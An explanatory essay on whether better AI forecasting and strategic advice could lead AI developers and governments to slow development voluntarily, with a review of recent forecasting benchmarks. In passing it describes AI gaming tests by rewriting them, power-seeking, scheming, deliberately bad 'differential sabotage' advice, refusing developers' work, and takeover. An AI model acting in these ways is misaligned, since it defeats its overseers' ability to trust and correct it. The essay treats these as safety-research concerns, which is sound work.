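# Could better AI forecasting and strategic advice lead developers and governments to slow AI down?

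## What is the proposal, and what would have to be true for it to work?

Some AI safety researchers think AI could help people decide to slow AI development. They expect AI systems to become better than people at forecasting events, analysing risks and advising on strategy. They think executives and officials who consulted such systems would see dangers they now overlook or discount, and would choose to slow down without a rival forcing them to. Most of the writing on this idea dates from 2024 or later, and it rests on several assumptions, each of which could fail separately.

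### The race, and why some researchers fear it

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies, several of them Chinese, are trying to build AI systems that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Superintelligent systems would go further and far outdo people at this work. Whoever builds them first may gain great wealth, and a state may also gain military power. Each competitor therefore has a reason to hurry, especially when the others seem close.

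Most calls for a slowdown come from a fear that humans could lose control of AI. Developers train AI systems by rewarding the outputs they prefer, and they have only imperfect ways of finding out what a system will pursue in a new situation. A system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. In a weak system this is a nuisance. For example, a coding assistant that has learned to make tests pass may rewrite the tests instead of fixing the code. A misaligned system that could outplan its overseers would be more dangerous, because it might seek money, computing power and freedom from interference, which help with almost any aim. An AI takeover would occur if misaligned systems gained lasting control over the world against human wishes. Researchers disagree widely about how likely that is, and some people dismiss the whole scenario.

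Time is scarce because AI research is intellectual work that AI systems could do themselves. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, which then do the same. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, describes this process as a feedback loop in his essay *AI for AI safety* (2025). If AI labour speeds up the loop but does little to make systems safe, he thinks disaster is likely, at least where the safety problem is fairly hard and nobody restrains development much. Developers acknowledge the danger too. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose published safety policies address AI systems that improve AI without human help.

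Safety research, legislation and treaties mostly move at a human pace, so some people want to slow AI development to allow more time for them. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen want an international deal to slow the race. Larsen would like the path to superintelligence to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Governments could use the extra years to work out policy on job losses and the concentration of power, and researchers could use them to work on how to control AI.

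### Slowdown, tools and advice

Restraint is any deliberate decision, by one actor or several together, not to build or deploy a more capable AI system as fast as possible. A voluntary slowdown is a kind of restraint in which developers or governments delay or limit AI development because they judge it wise, not because a rival forces them to. For example, an AI company might hold back a finished model for three months because its own tests gave worrying results.

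Epistemic tools are AI systems that help people work out what is true or likely, such as forecasters, fact-checkers, scenario simulators and systems that analyse public information. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes an everyday example. When someone reads an article that blames data centres for a town's bad water, a small card appears beside the claim and explains that farming caused the contamination. AI systems draft these cards, and the software shows only those it predicts a broad range of readers will find helpful.

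Strategic advice goes beyond predicting what is likely and recommends what an actor should do, given its aims and what others may do. For example, an estate agent gives strategic advice by telling a couple how much to bid on a house, based on their budget and a guess about the other bidders. An AI adviser is an AI system that a person, company or government consults for forecasts or strategic advice. This includes a chatbot that someone asks whether to accept a job offer, and a system that a ministry asks how a rival state would respond to an export ban.

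Advice can be wrong even when the forecast behind it is well founded, and two companies that accept the same forecast could need different advice. If a forecast gives a new model a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, whether a company should delay the model also depends on how much the company minds a disaster, how much it minds losing its market, and what it thinks its competitors will do in the meantime.

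### Where the idea came from

Lukas Finnveden's *Project ideas* (January 2024) lists ways to make AI more likely to help people work out what is true and less likely to persuade them of falsehoods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, the researcher Carl Shulman discussed how trustworthy AI advisers with superhuman abilities might change government. Forethought's longer piece, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (August 2024), argues that most of the risk of AI takeover comes from mistakes that better-informed leaders would not make. Finnveden credits Shulman with many of its ideas.

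Finnveden also distinguished AI that is useful for understanding the world (forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy) from AI that is useful for building things (coding, biological research, robotics). It is easier to train AI systems for building, because builders usually find out quickly whether something works. Understanding depends more on messy evidence from many fields, and politics distorts it more. By default, AI companies might therefore put nearly all their effort into technical research and little into forecasting and strategy. Finnveden wanted people to show AI companies and governments early on what AI advice could do, because they will get access to the strongest systems first and make the most important decisions.

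Two more pieces appeared in March 2025, Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* and Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security*. In the latter, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed speeding up AI applications that help humanity survive, such as forecasters, fact-checkers and automated negotiators. One intended use was to help companies and countries "go slow enough" to be confident of safety. A practical attraction of the proposal is that anyone with money and skill can build a better forecasting tool without asking permission, whereas delaying a dangerous technology may require a consensus. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that when AI is advancing quickly, developing a protective capability a few months sooner could be enough to put it into use before the dangerous capability it guards against arrives.

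All of these writers treated a slowdown as one of several benefits of better information, but two later authors made it central. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber predicts that people who listened to trustworthy AI advisers could avert a runaway acceleration of AI. The essay is undated, but Goldhaber had cited it by 6 February 2026, in a comment on *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, a post that the computer scientist Wei Dai had published three days earlier. Dai's post suggests that AI systems with enough strategic skill might judge recursive self-improvement too dangerous and help people arrange a pause. Goldhaber responded with a second essay, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). All of these are arguments, and none of these writers had an example of an AI adviser slowing anyone down.

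### Three security factors

Carlsmith gives the clearest account of where advice would fit among the other ways of making AI safe. He names three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast the risk of a given kind of AI development. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back AI development when safety requires it.

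A simple model in Carlsmith's preceding essay shows how the three work together. Each developer has a capability frontier, F, the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, S, the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep F at or below S. Safety progress raises S, risk evaluation estimates S and how close F is to it, and capability restraint keeps F from passing S. Carlsmith acknowledges that the model reduces capability, which has many dimensions, to a single one and treats safety as a yes-or-no matter.

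He illustrates it with an expedition into a dark cave, where parts of the floor are covered in toxic slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers carry a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a weak flashlight (risk evaluation). They also need the self-control to stand still until the way is clear (capability restraint), because a brighter flashlight won't help them if they aren't willing to stop.

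AI labour could strengthen all three factors. Carlsmith thinks its most important use is in safety progress, where AI systems would research how to make their successors safe. Advice mainly affects the other two. In risk evaluation, AI systems can help design and run tests, weigh costs against benefits, and forecast. Carlsmith singles out forecasting because it gives concrete, numerical feedback. Once the outcome is known, developers can score the forecast and use the scores to train and evaluate the system.

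Better AI forecasts and advice could lead to capability restraint in several ways. Carlsmith calls one of these "individual caution". A developer with better forecasts understands more clearly what will happen if it goes ahead, and good advice may help it decide more wisely by its own standards. AI systems might also help rivals coordinate by acting as negotiators, finding deals that suit both sides, or designing ways to make promises credible. They could also help explain the risks to the public. But Carlsmith cautions that if governments could already arrange a global pause and lack only the political will, it is unclear how much AI labour would add.

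### Persuading and forcing

Carlsmith's capability restraint includes advice and negotiation, but also cyberattacks that shut down dangerous projects and, at the extreme, military enforcement. AI could help with all of these. The proposal here covers only the methods that work by changing minds. A country that slows down because a cyberattack disabled its data centres has not been persuaded that slowing down is wise, and it will probably start again when it can.

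Some cases are close to the line between voluntary and forced slowdowns. Goldhaber mentions "Mutually Assured Malfunction", a standoff in which every side has a reason to sabotage any rival that is about to pull decisively ahead. A government that holds back only because it expects such an attack is giving in to a threat, even if an AI adviser predicted the attack. A treaty with inspectors and penalties can still be voluntary if states sign it because they judge that limits on everyone serve them better than a race. When a government orders its own companies to slow down, the government makes the choice, and the companies may well resent it.

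Dai also distinguishes AI systems that advise people to stop from AI systems that refuse to do the research. Refusal requires the systems to go against their developers, and Dai expects companies to train that behaviour away fairly easily. Advice leaves the decision with people, so the proposal depends heavily on how they respond.

### Six conditions

For AI advice to bring about a voluntary slowdown that is wise as well as real, roughly six things have to be true.

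1. The analysis is accurate. On questions about AI risk, about what rivals will do and about the effects of delay, AI advisers do better than the people who now decide.
2. Others can recognise its accuracy. A minister who cannot tell a sound adviser from a merely fluent one has little reason to change course for either.
3. Interests do not bend it. The developer's profits, the user's wish to hear agreeable things and any unintended aims of the AI system itself leave the answer alone.
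4. The truth favours restraint. An honest weighing of the dangers, the benefits and the competition comes out on the side of going more slowly.
5. Rivals can restrain themselves together, so that the cautious do not simply hand the lead to the reckless.
6. Those in charge act on what they learn.

Goldhaber's essay contains a shorter version of this chain, which leaves more to assumption than the six conditions do. Goldhaber argues that AI advisers will warn against a runaway acceleration whenever it is a real danger, and that humanity could coordinate around the warning, if three things are true: people turn to advisers they trust, the advisers deserve that trust because they reason well, and different advisers share enough common ground to trust one another's reasoning. He assumes that the advisers will give good answers, and worries more about whether anyone could confirm that they are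 good.

Requiring all six conditions to hold is demanding, even if each looks likely on its own. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all six holding would be about 26 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it would be about 53 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, and the conditions are not independent. For instance, a long public record of correct forecasts would make an adviser's accuracy easier to recognise and might also make leaders more willing to listen.

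Unlike the other conditions, the fourth is a matter of fact that no engineer or diplomat can change. If it is false and the others hold, the advisers would work as intended and recommend going faster. Goldhaber accepts this and opposes building advisers to push a chosen policy, because rivals would have no reason to trust them.

The fifth condition has a partial exception. In a later essay, Carlsmith describes "burning a lead", in which a developer that is well ahead slows down on its own and uses the time to work on safety. This needs nobody else's agreement, but it can last only until the others catch up. A developer can also drop out of the race altogether, but those who remain would still create the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*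 (2025). If OpenAI closed, they write, another company or country would take its place, and if its chief executive tried to close it, the company and its backer Microsoft would resist and might replace him. On their account, persuading one executive achieves very little. Eric Drexler is more hopeful about what understanding alone can do, suggesting in *Large Knowledge Models* (2025) that seemingly conflicting interests would tend to align if people understood their options.

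All six conditions also have to hold in time. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot", a period when AI systems are capable enough to improve the security factors radically but, given the precautions around them, still can't take power from humanity. He is unsure whether this period will exist, or last long if it does. He says it may start earlier for some kinds of help than for others. For example, AI systems might become useful for coordination before they are good enough for alignment research, the work of giving AI systems the aims people intend. That would help the proposal, but one of Goldhaber's own doubts is that advisers with sound judgement may take much longer to build than systems that are just more intelligent.

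## Why do proponents expect better information to produce restraint?

Proponents argue that almost no executive or head of government wants misaligned AI systems to take over the world, since they would lose power along with everyone else. If one of them builds such a system anyway, the most likely explanation is that they misjudged the danger. Better information should prevent some of those misjudgements and so lead to more caution.

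### Unforced errors

Lukas Finnveden, writing for Forethought in 2024, thinks the vast majority of powerful people don't want an AI takeover, but that many underestimate the risk. He called most of the ways a takeover could happen "unforced errors", a tennis term for missing a shot that the opponent did not make difficult. His own probability of AI takeover would more than halve if he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. If people are well calibrated, things they give a 20 per cent chance, for example, happen about a fifth of the time.

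An example with invented numbers shows how the risk of a takeover could fall by half or more. In this example, there are 100 equally likely futures, and in 40 of them developers reach a point where racing ahead would probably end in a takeover. In 30 of those 40, the people in charge underestimate the danger and carry on, and 60 per cent of the time a takeover follows, for a total of 18. In the other 10, they recognise the danger and take precautions that cut the rate to 20 per cent, which adds 2 more takeovers and brings the total to 20. If they recognised the danger in all 40, the 20 per cent rate would apply to every case and the total would fall to 8.

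This result depends heavily on what people do once they recognise the danger. If competition pushes them to continue, so that recognition lowers the rate only from 60 to 50 per cent, universal recognition reduces the total from 23 takeovers to 20. With the other numbers unchanged, the total halves only if recognition cuts the rate to about 26 per cent or less. So anyone who expects a halving must be fairly optimistic about how informed people would behave.

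Finnveden expects that a state which saw a significant probability of AI takeover would stop the race among its own companies. He is less sure that states would stop racing each other, especially if they see the gap between winning and losing as comparable to the gap between losing and an AI takeover. But he is still "decently optimistic" that states would find a way to stop if everyone involved put the probability of takeover at 20 per cent or more.

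He also gives two reasons why people get the risk wrong. Some make honest mistakes. Others want a certain answer to be true, and unclear evidence lets them believe it while still thinking of themselves as truth-seekers. Clearer evidence helps with both. An executive whose fortune depends on a product launch can easily dismiss a vague worry, but would find it harder to dismiss a specific forecast from a system that had been right about the last four launches.

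### Better beliefs and better decisions

Better forecasts and better advice can each produce the "individual caution" that Carlsmith described in *AI for AI safety*, but sometimes only one of them would help. Suppose a company's board believes that a planned training run has a 3 per cent chance of going disastrously wrong, while the company's own policy sets the limit at 1 per cent. The project is already late, and nobody wants to bring up the conflict. The board would learn nothing new from a better forecast, but an adviser that pointed out the conflict and worked out the cost of a two-month delay might change the vote.

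In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith warns that actors in a race may have false beliefs about the outcomes, behave irrationally, or have values that favour socially destructive actions. Forecasts could correct the false beliefs and advice could reduce the irrationality, but neither would change the actors' values. Forethought concedes that people can make decisions that they fully endorse but that are bad for the world, though it still thinks things generally go better when people decide well by their own standards.

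AI takeover is a favourable case for the view that better information produces restraint, because a takeover would also ruin whoever caused it, whereas a factory owner who pollutes a river can avoid the harm by living upstream. Still, some people accept large risks to themselves for a large enough reward, as a mountaineer may reasonably accept a 5 per cent chance of dying on a climb. A developer who accepted the same odds in pursuit of superintelligence would also impose that risk on eight billion other people, and an adviser that served only the developer's aims might not advise against it.

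### Advice against building successors

In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Wei Dai speculates that strategically skilled AI advisers might favour a pause because they may realise that they are not good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy to manage recursive self-improvement.

Dai calls a pause reached with AI's help an alternative "victory condition", an outcome that safety researchers could aim for. It would suit people who are fairly confident that systems near human level will be aligned but worry about what comes after. Dai had previously hoped to make AI systems better at philosophy so that they could guide people through the whole transition, but came to think this may be too hard. High-level strategy is hard for some of the same reasons, since there is little real-world feedback and training depends on human judgement. But Dai thinks the target is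 clearer, and that strategic skill can build on simpler, more easily trained kinds of planning.

Dai expects more from AI systems giving advice than from their refusing to help build their successors. Companies could train refusals away, and the systems might not choose to refuse in the first place, just as many humans choose to do such work. Dai therefore wants people to deliberately improve the systems' strategic competence, and the systems to then work towards a pause through argument and advice.

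The plan could backfire. Dai notes that if systems near human level are misaligned, better strategy would make it easier for them to take over. They might also give bad advice on purpose. Carlsmith worries about "differential sabotage", in which power-seeking systems do worse work on safety than on other tasks. Such a system might design chips very well but give subtly useless advice about whether to stop. Finnveden accepts that anyone worried about misalignment should trust AI advice less, but thinks there may be a period when developers have aligned the current systems and still have good reason to fear the next ones. Dai's plan also depends on such a period.

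Goldhaber similarly predicts that trusted advisers that reason soundly and share common ground would advise against an intelligence explosion "if and only if this is in fact a real danger". An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in capabilities that recursive self-improvement might cause.

"If and only if" implies that the advisers will neither miss a real danger nor raise a false alarm. Sound reasoning can't guarantee this, because the evidence may be thin or misleading. If the evidence supports a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a good adviser might well warn against going ahead, but in 85 cases out of 100 the warning would turn out to be a false alarm. Goldhaber's claim is more plausible if "a real danger" means a serious risk on the available evidence, though that leaves open how large a risk would justify waiting.

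Goldhaber requires AI advisers to share a way of reasoning because he doesn't assume that they will be perfectly rational. He mentions a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which shows that two perfectly rational people with the same prior beliefs must have equal estimates if those estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Advisers from different companies would probably not start with the same prior beliefs either, since their developers train them on different data and towards different ideals.

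### Buying time

Ryan Greenblatt considers a later stage, in which people also hand most decisions over to AI. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, he imagines AI systems doing virtually all the work of building safe successors, managing outside risks and making strategic choices. Humans would keep control of long-run questions such as how to govern the Earth.

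These systems would need a lead over outside dangers, such as a careless rival developing something worse. Greenblatt supposes, for example, that getting safely through a burst of recursive self-improvement takes three months of lead time. A project with only a one-month lead might still get through safely, because its AI systems could gain more time along the way. They could do this by coordinating with foreign adversaries or sabotaging them, arguing for government policies, and spreading good safety methods to other developers, who would then behave more rationally.

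Greenblatt tentatively gives such systems a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead, provided the handover starts well. That is a big proviso, because he assumes that someone has separately dealt with scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against the people relying on it, and with other problems that could make tests of its behaviour misleading. He also thinks that a rushed handover poses huge risks and that finding more time beforehand would be far better.

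Only some of these methods would produce a voluntary slowdown, and sabotage is not one of them. The systems also would not always recommend restraint. Greenblatt points out that a project might sometimes reduce overall risk by pushing capabilities past the level at which it can be confident of alignment, for instance to gain the ability to slow others down. He also expects a decades-long pause to be harder to achieve than continued reliance on AI systems.

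### Multiplying the six conditions

The chance that all six conditions hold is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second if the first holds, times the chance of the third if the first two hold, and so on. The numbers below are invented, but they vary because some conditions may be harder to meet than others.

| Condition | Chance, if the earlier ones hold | Chance that all so far hold |
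|---|---|---|
| The analysis is accurate | 90% | 90% |
| Others can recognise its accuracy | 70% | 63% |
| Interests do not bend it | 70% | 44% |
| The truth favours restraint | 70% | 31% |
| Rivals can restrain themselves together | 40% | 12% |
| Those in charge act on what they learn | 50% | 6% |

Multiplied together, the chances come to about 6 per cent, though none is hopeless on its own. Raising accuracy, the easiest condition to meet, from 90 to 100 per cent would only bring the total to about 7 per cent, whereas doubling the chance of joint restraint would double it.

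Estimating each condition separately and then multiplying can easily give too low an answer, because conditions that share a cause tend to hold or fail together. If six conditions are independent and each has an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is about 26 per cent. Suppose instead that there is a two-thirds chance that rigorous public testing of AI advisers becomes routine, and that five of the conditions each have a 95 per cent chance of holding if it does and a 50 per cent chance if it doesn't. The sixth condition, that the truth favours restraint, stays at 80 per cent because testing can't affect it. Each condition still has an 80 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all six hold rises to about 42 per cent.

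Correlation can also work against the proposal. Finnveden points out that people may support a new method of finding the truth while they expect it to confirm their beliefs, then turn against it once they learn that it won't. If the truth does favour restraint, those with most to lose from a slowdown may stop trusting the advisers because they recommend it, which would make the last condition less likely to hold in that case.

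The product is the chance that all six conditions hold, but advice could do some good even if only some of them do. Finnveden's estimated halving of takeover risk, for example, requires only that people come to hold calibrated beliefs. His estimate already allows for the chance that they fail to coordinate or act, so multiplying it by the probabilities of all six conditions would count those failures twice. In the earlier example, calibrated beliefs prevented 12 takeovers in 100 futures. The first three conditions in the table have a 44 per cent chance of all holding. If they are enough to produce calibrated beliefs, the expected benefit is about 5 fewer takeovers in 100 futures.

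### People who already see the danger

A commenter on Dai's post objected that plenty of humans are already strategically competent enough to see that building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but they lack the ability to coordinate the world. If so, an AI adviser that explained the danger would tell them what they already know.

Events in September 2026 support this objection. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours on a Saturday. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay warning that rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the essay's direction. Their agreement came after an Anthropic researcher who had warned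 of the threat to humanity resigned, the Associated Press reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026).

Huamani and Chan noted that the labs could, in theory, slow down at any time. But they were competing with one another, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for potentially record-breaking stock market listings (though OpenAI had postponed its own beyond 2026), and the White House did not want to lose its edge over China. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies led those of authoritarian states, or Chinese projects would pull ahead. Fortune (2026) had already reported in June that Anthropic would support a pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped on the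 same terms. Six American companies signed a White House accord on 29 September, but *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices, which is less than a slowdown.

The executives may not have been entirely sincere. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think an earlier Anthropic proposal was "a genuine call to slow down". If the executives were bluffing, we can learn little from the episode about whether people who see the danger can coordinate. But the objection is strong if they meant it, because some of the best-informed people in the industry agreed with one another and still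 needed others to act with them.

One reply is that some of the people who have to agree don't see the danger. Carlsmith points out that an actor who doesn't believe in the risk will rush ahead whatever the others do, and won't even want a deal in which everyone slows down. Berkowitz reported that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Where false beliefs keep people out of a deal, better information could help bring them in.

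In a reply to Dai's post, Goldhaber says he expects strategic skill to improve along with AI capabilities in general, but thinks reasoning that different actors can check and trust is scarcer. Such reasoning could give them common knowledge of the danger, so that each could act knowing that the others saw it too. This matters most if the race resembles a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best if the other side cooperates and risky if it does not. Carlsmith thinks it may, in which case assuming that a rival will never slow down can be self-fulfilling.

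Some forms of restraint need no treaty. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* counts it as slowing down if researchers agree not to develop certain systems until they are safe, or if widespread concern moves people and money to other projects. A persuasive adviser could encourage both.

Carlsmith doubts that AI labour will help as much with restraint as it could with technical safety research, because restraint depends so heavily on the interests and decisions of people and institutions. He also expects political will to change as AI affects more lives and evidence of its dangers accumulates, which could happen without AI advisers. Another warning would be of little use to executives who already want to slow down, but advisers would have more to offer officials and investors who still doubt the danger, and governments that do not know what their rivals believe.

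## How well do AI systems forecast and analyse strategy now?

AI advice can bring about a wise slowdown only if AI advisers do better than the people who now make the decisions. Researchers know most about how well AI systems forecast, which is the easiest part of an adviser's work to score. In 2026 the best AI forecasters became about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months. Researchers have much less evidence about how well AI systems judge the effects of a decision or foresee unprecedented events.

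### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters combine large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, with software that takes them through a series of steps. If an official asks whether an AI company will release its next model late, the system first turns this into a question precise enough to score, such as whether the public will be able to use the model by 30 June. In February 2026 Forethought sketched a tool that would forecast several precise versions of a question and explain how the answers might differ from what the user meant.

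Writing good forecasting questions is difficult. Good Judgment is a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, people with a tested record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. According to its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the AI systems in its trials wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data or missed the political context that would make the answer useful.

Next, the system looks for a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened. If the company missed 4 of its last 10 announced dates, the base rate for a late release is 40 per cent. The system then searches for evidence about this particular case, and often searches again in light of what it finds. News that outside testers already have the model might bring the estimate down to 25 per cent. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that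 AI systems can do a week of his research in half an hour. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes how, for one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents that Ethiopia's election board had posted.

The system repeats the exercise several times, often with different language models, and combines the answers. If five runs give 20, 25, 25, 30 and 90 per cent, the median is 25 per cent, so the faulty 90 per cent answer doesn't distort the result.

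Finally, many systems correct for their own past errors. In Platt scaling, a common method, developers take a record of old forecasts and outcomes and use it to choose two numbers, *a* and *b*, in this equation:

new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds

The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The correction moves new forecasts away from 50 per cent if the old ones were too timid (*b* above 1), and towards 50 per cent if they were overconfident (*b* below 1). With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.3, for example, 25 per cent becomes about 19 per cent. Some developers also forbid extreme answers, because one confident misreading can cancel a season's gains.

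The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular tournaments for AI forecasters and surveys the people who build them. Metaculus (2026) reviewed 11 of its own analyses and found that the choice of language model made the most difference in the early tournaments. The software around the model started to matter more in autumn 2025, once nearly everyone was using a strong model. Winners that season called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 for the rest. The 15 best AI forecasters spent only about $1.40 per question. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), a post based partly on conversations with researchers in the field. Even if AI systems were no more accurate, officials could afford to ask them far more questions.

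### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose five companies each promise a model by 30 June and four of them deliver. A forecaster who gave each company an 80 per cent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on each of the four that delivered and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 on the fifth, which averages 0.16. Someone who was certain that all five would deliver scores 0.20, and someone who gave each company a 50 per cent chance scores 0.25.

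The first forecaster was perfectly calibrated but could not tell which company would be late. A forecaster who gave the four punctual companies 95 per cent and the late one 20 per cent would score 0.01. A good forecaster therefore needs both calibration and the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. Small differences in the score can matter. In Metaculus's analysis, Platt scaling improved the bots' scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016.

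### Level with the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as stock prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where many people have already bet or given estimates. Market questions more often require judgement about one-off events.

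In October 2025, superforecasters were still more accurate than AI models. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081, where lower is better, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system, which led the ranking, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

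The evidence for parity was strongest for Cassi. If its system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, about 41 per cent of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems the figure was about 15 per cent, so they could plausibly be modestly less accurate than the superforecasters. The institute thought the results fitted parity better than they fitted an AI lead.

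Metaculus's tournaments provide a separate check. In each one, a team of ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their track records, answers some of the same questions as the bots. In spring 2026 there were 99 shared questions, on subjects from petrol prices to whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots for the bot team by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions could not help them get selected.

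Each team's forecast was usually the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus then compared the probabilities that the two teams had given to what actually happened:

bots' score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero means that the bots and the professionals did equally well. If the bots gave the eventual outcome 60 per cent and the professionals gave it 66 per cent, the bots score about −9.5. Ben Wilson of Metaculus reported the average scores by season in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December 2026.

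| Season | Bots' average score | Did the professionals win by more than chance would explain? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the right answer about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means they gave it about a quarter of one per cent less. The p-value for the summer result was 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94 per cent of the time. This doesn't prove that the two were equal, because the p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way. The result is consistent with a small lead for either side, but not with a gap close to the one in 2025.

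Individual professionals still did somewhat better than individual bots. They took nine of the top ten places in the spring and six in the summer, including the top four. Adding weaker bots to the team lowered its score, and all 274 bots together scored −12.08.

General-purpose AI models did less well against a stronger benchmark, the betting market. Ding and Guo (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four leading models research and forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. None had a better Brier score than the bookmaker's odds. In 92 per cent of matches, all four picked the same result as most likely. Many matches have an obvious favourite, but this level of agreement is still a reason not to treat the shared view of several AI advisers as independent opinions.

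### Old baselines and copied prices

Within days, Good Judgment objected to the claim that AI systems had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. The superforecasters had answered their questions only once, in July 2024, and the AI systems had been improving since. Because the two groups answered different questions, the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although earlier research had shown they do better in teams.

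The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that a comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but seems not to have published any results by early December. Metaculus's tournaments avoid both problems, since the professionals forecast the same questions as the AI systems in the same season and can talk to one another. In July Good Judgment could still point out that the professionals had won every Metaculus contest "by a large margin", but the spring and summer results have since weakened that argument considerably.

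Another objection is that AI systems may be copying probabilities they are given. For each market question, ForecastBench shows entrants the probability that the market or platform gave ten days before forecasts are due. These probabilities are fairly accurate, so an entrant can do well by repeating them. GPT-4.5 apparently did so. Good Judgment cites the ForecastBench team's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these probabilities and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

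In *The Copier Line*, a forum post from August 2026, Dominus (2026) calculated that an entrant that only repeated the market price would score 70.93 on ForecastBench's 100-point scale. Answering 50 per cent every time scores 50. The benchmark's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better to copy it exactly. Dominus also compared 527 entries with the price they had seen. Of these, 442 did worse than the price by more than chance would explain, and none did reliably better.

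Among hundreds of entries, a few will beat the price by luck, so Dominus required stronger evidence that an entry "reliably" beat it than a single test would need. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to meeting that standard, and each would have passed if tested alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Other people had singled out both before Dominus did the analysis, so their results are less likely to be luck.

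The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning, so copying doesn't explain away the parity result. But the result is limited, because the best AI system and the best people both seem to have added a little to an estimate that a crowd had already made. On about half the questions the crowd was nearly certain, with a price within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100. An official who wants to know whether a foreign laboratory would match a three-month delay will usually have no price to start from.

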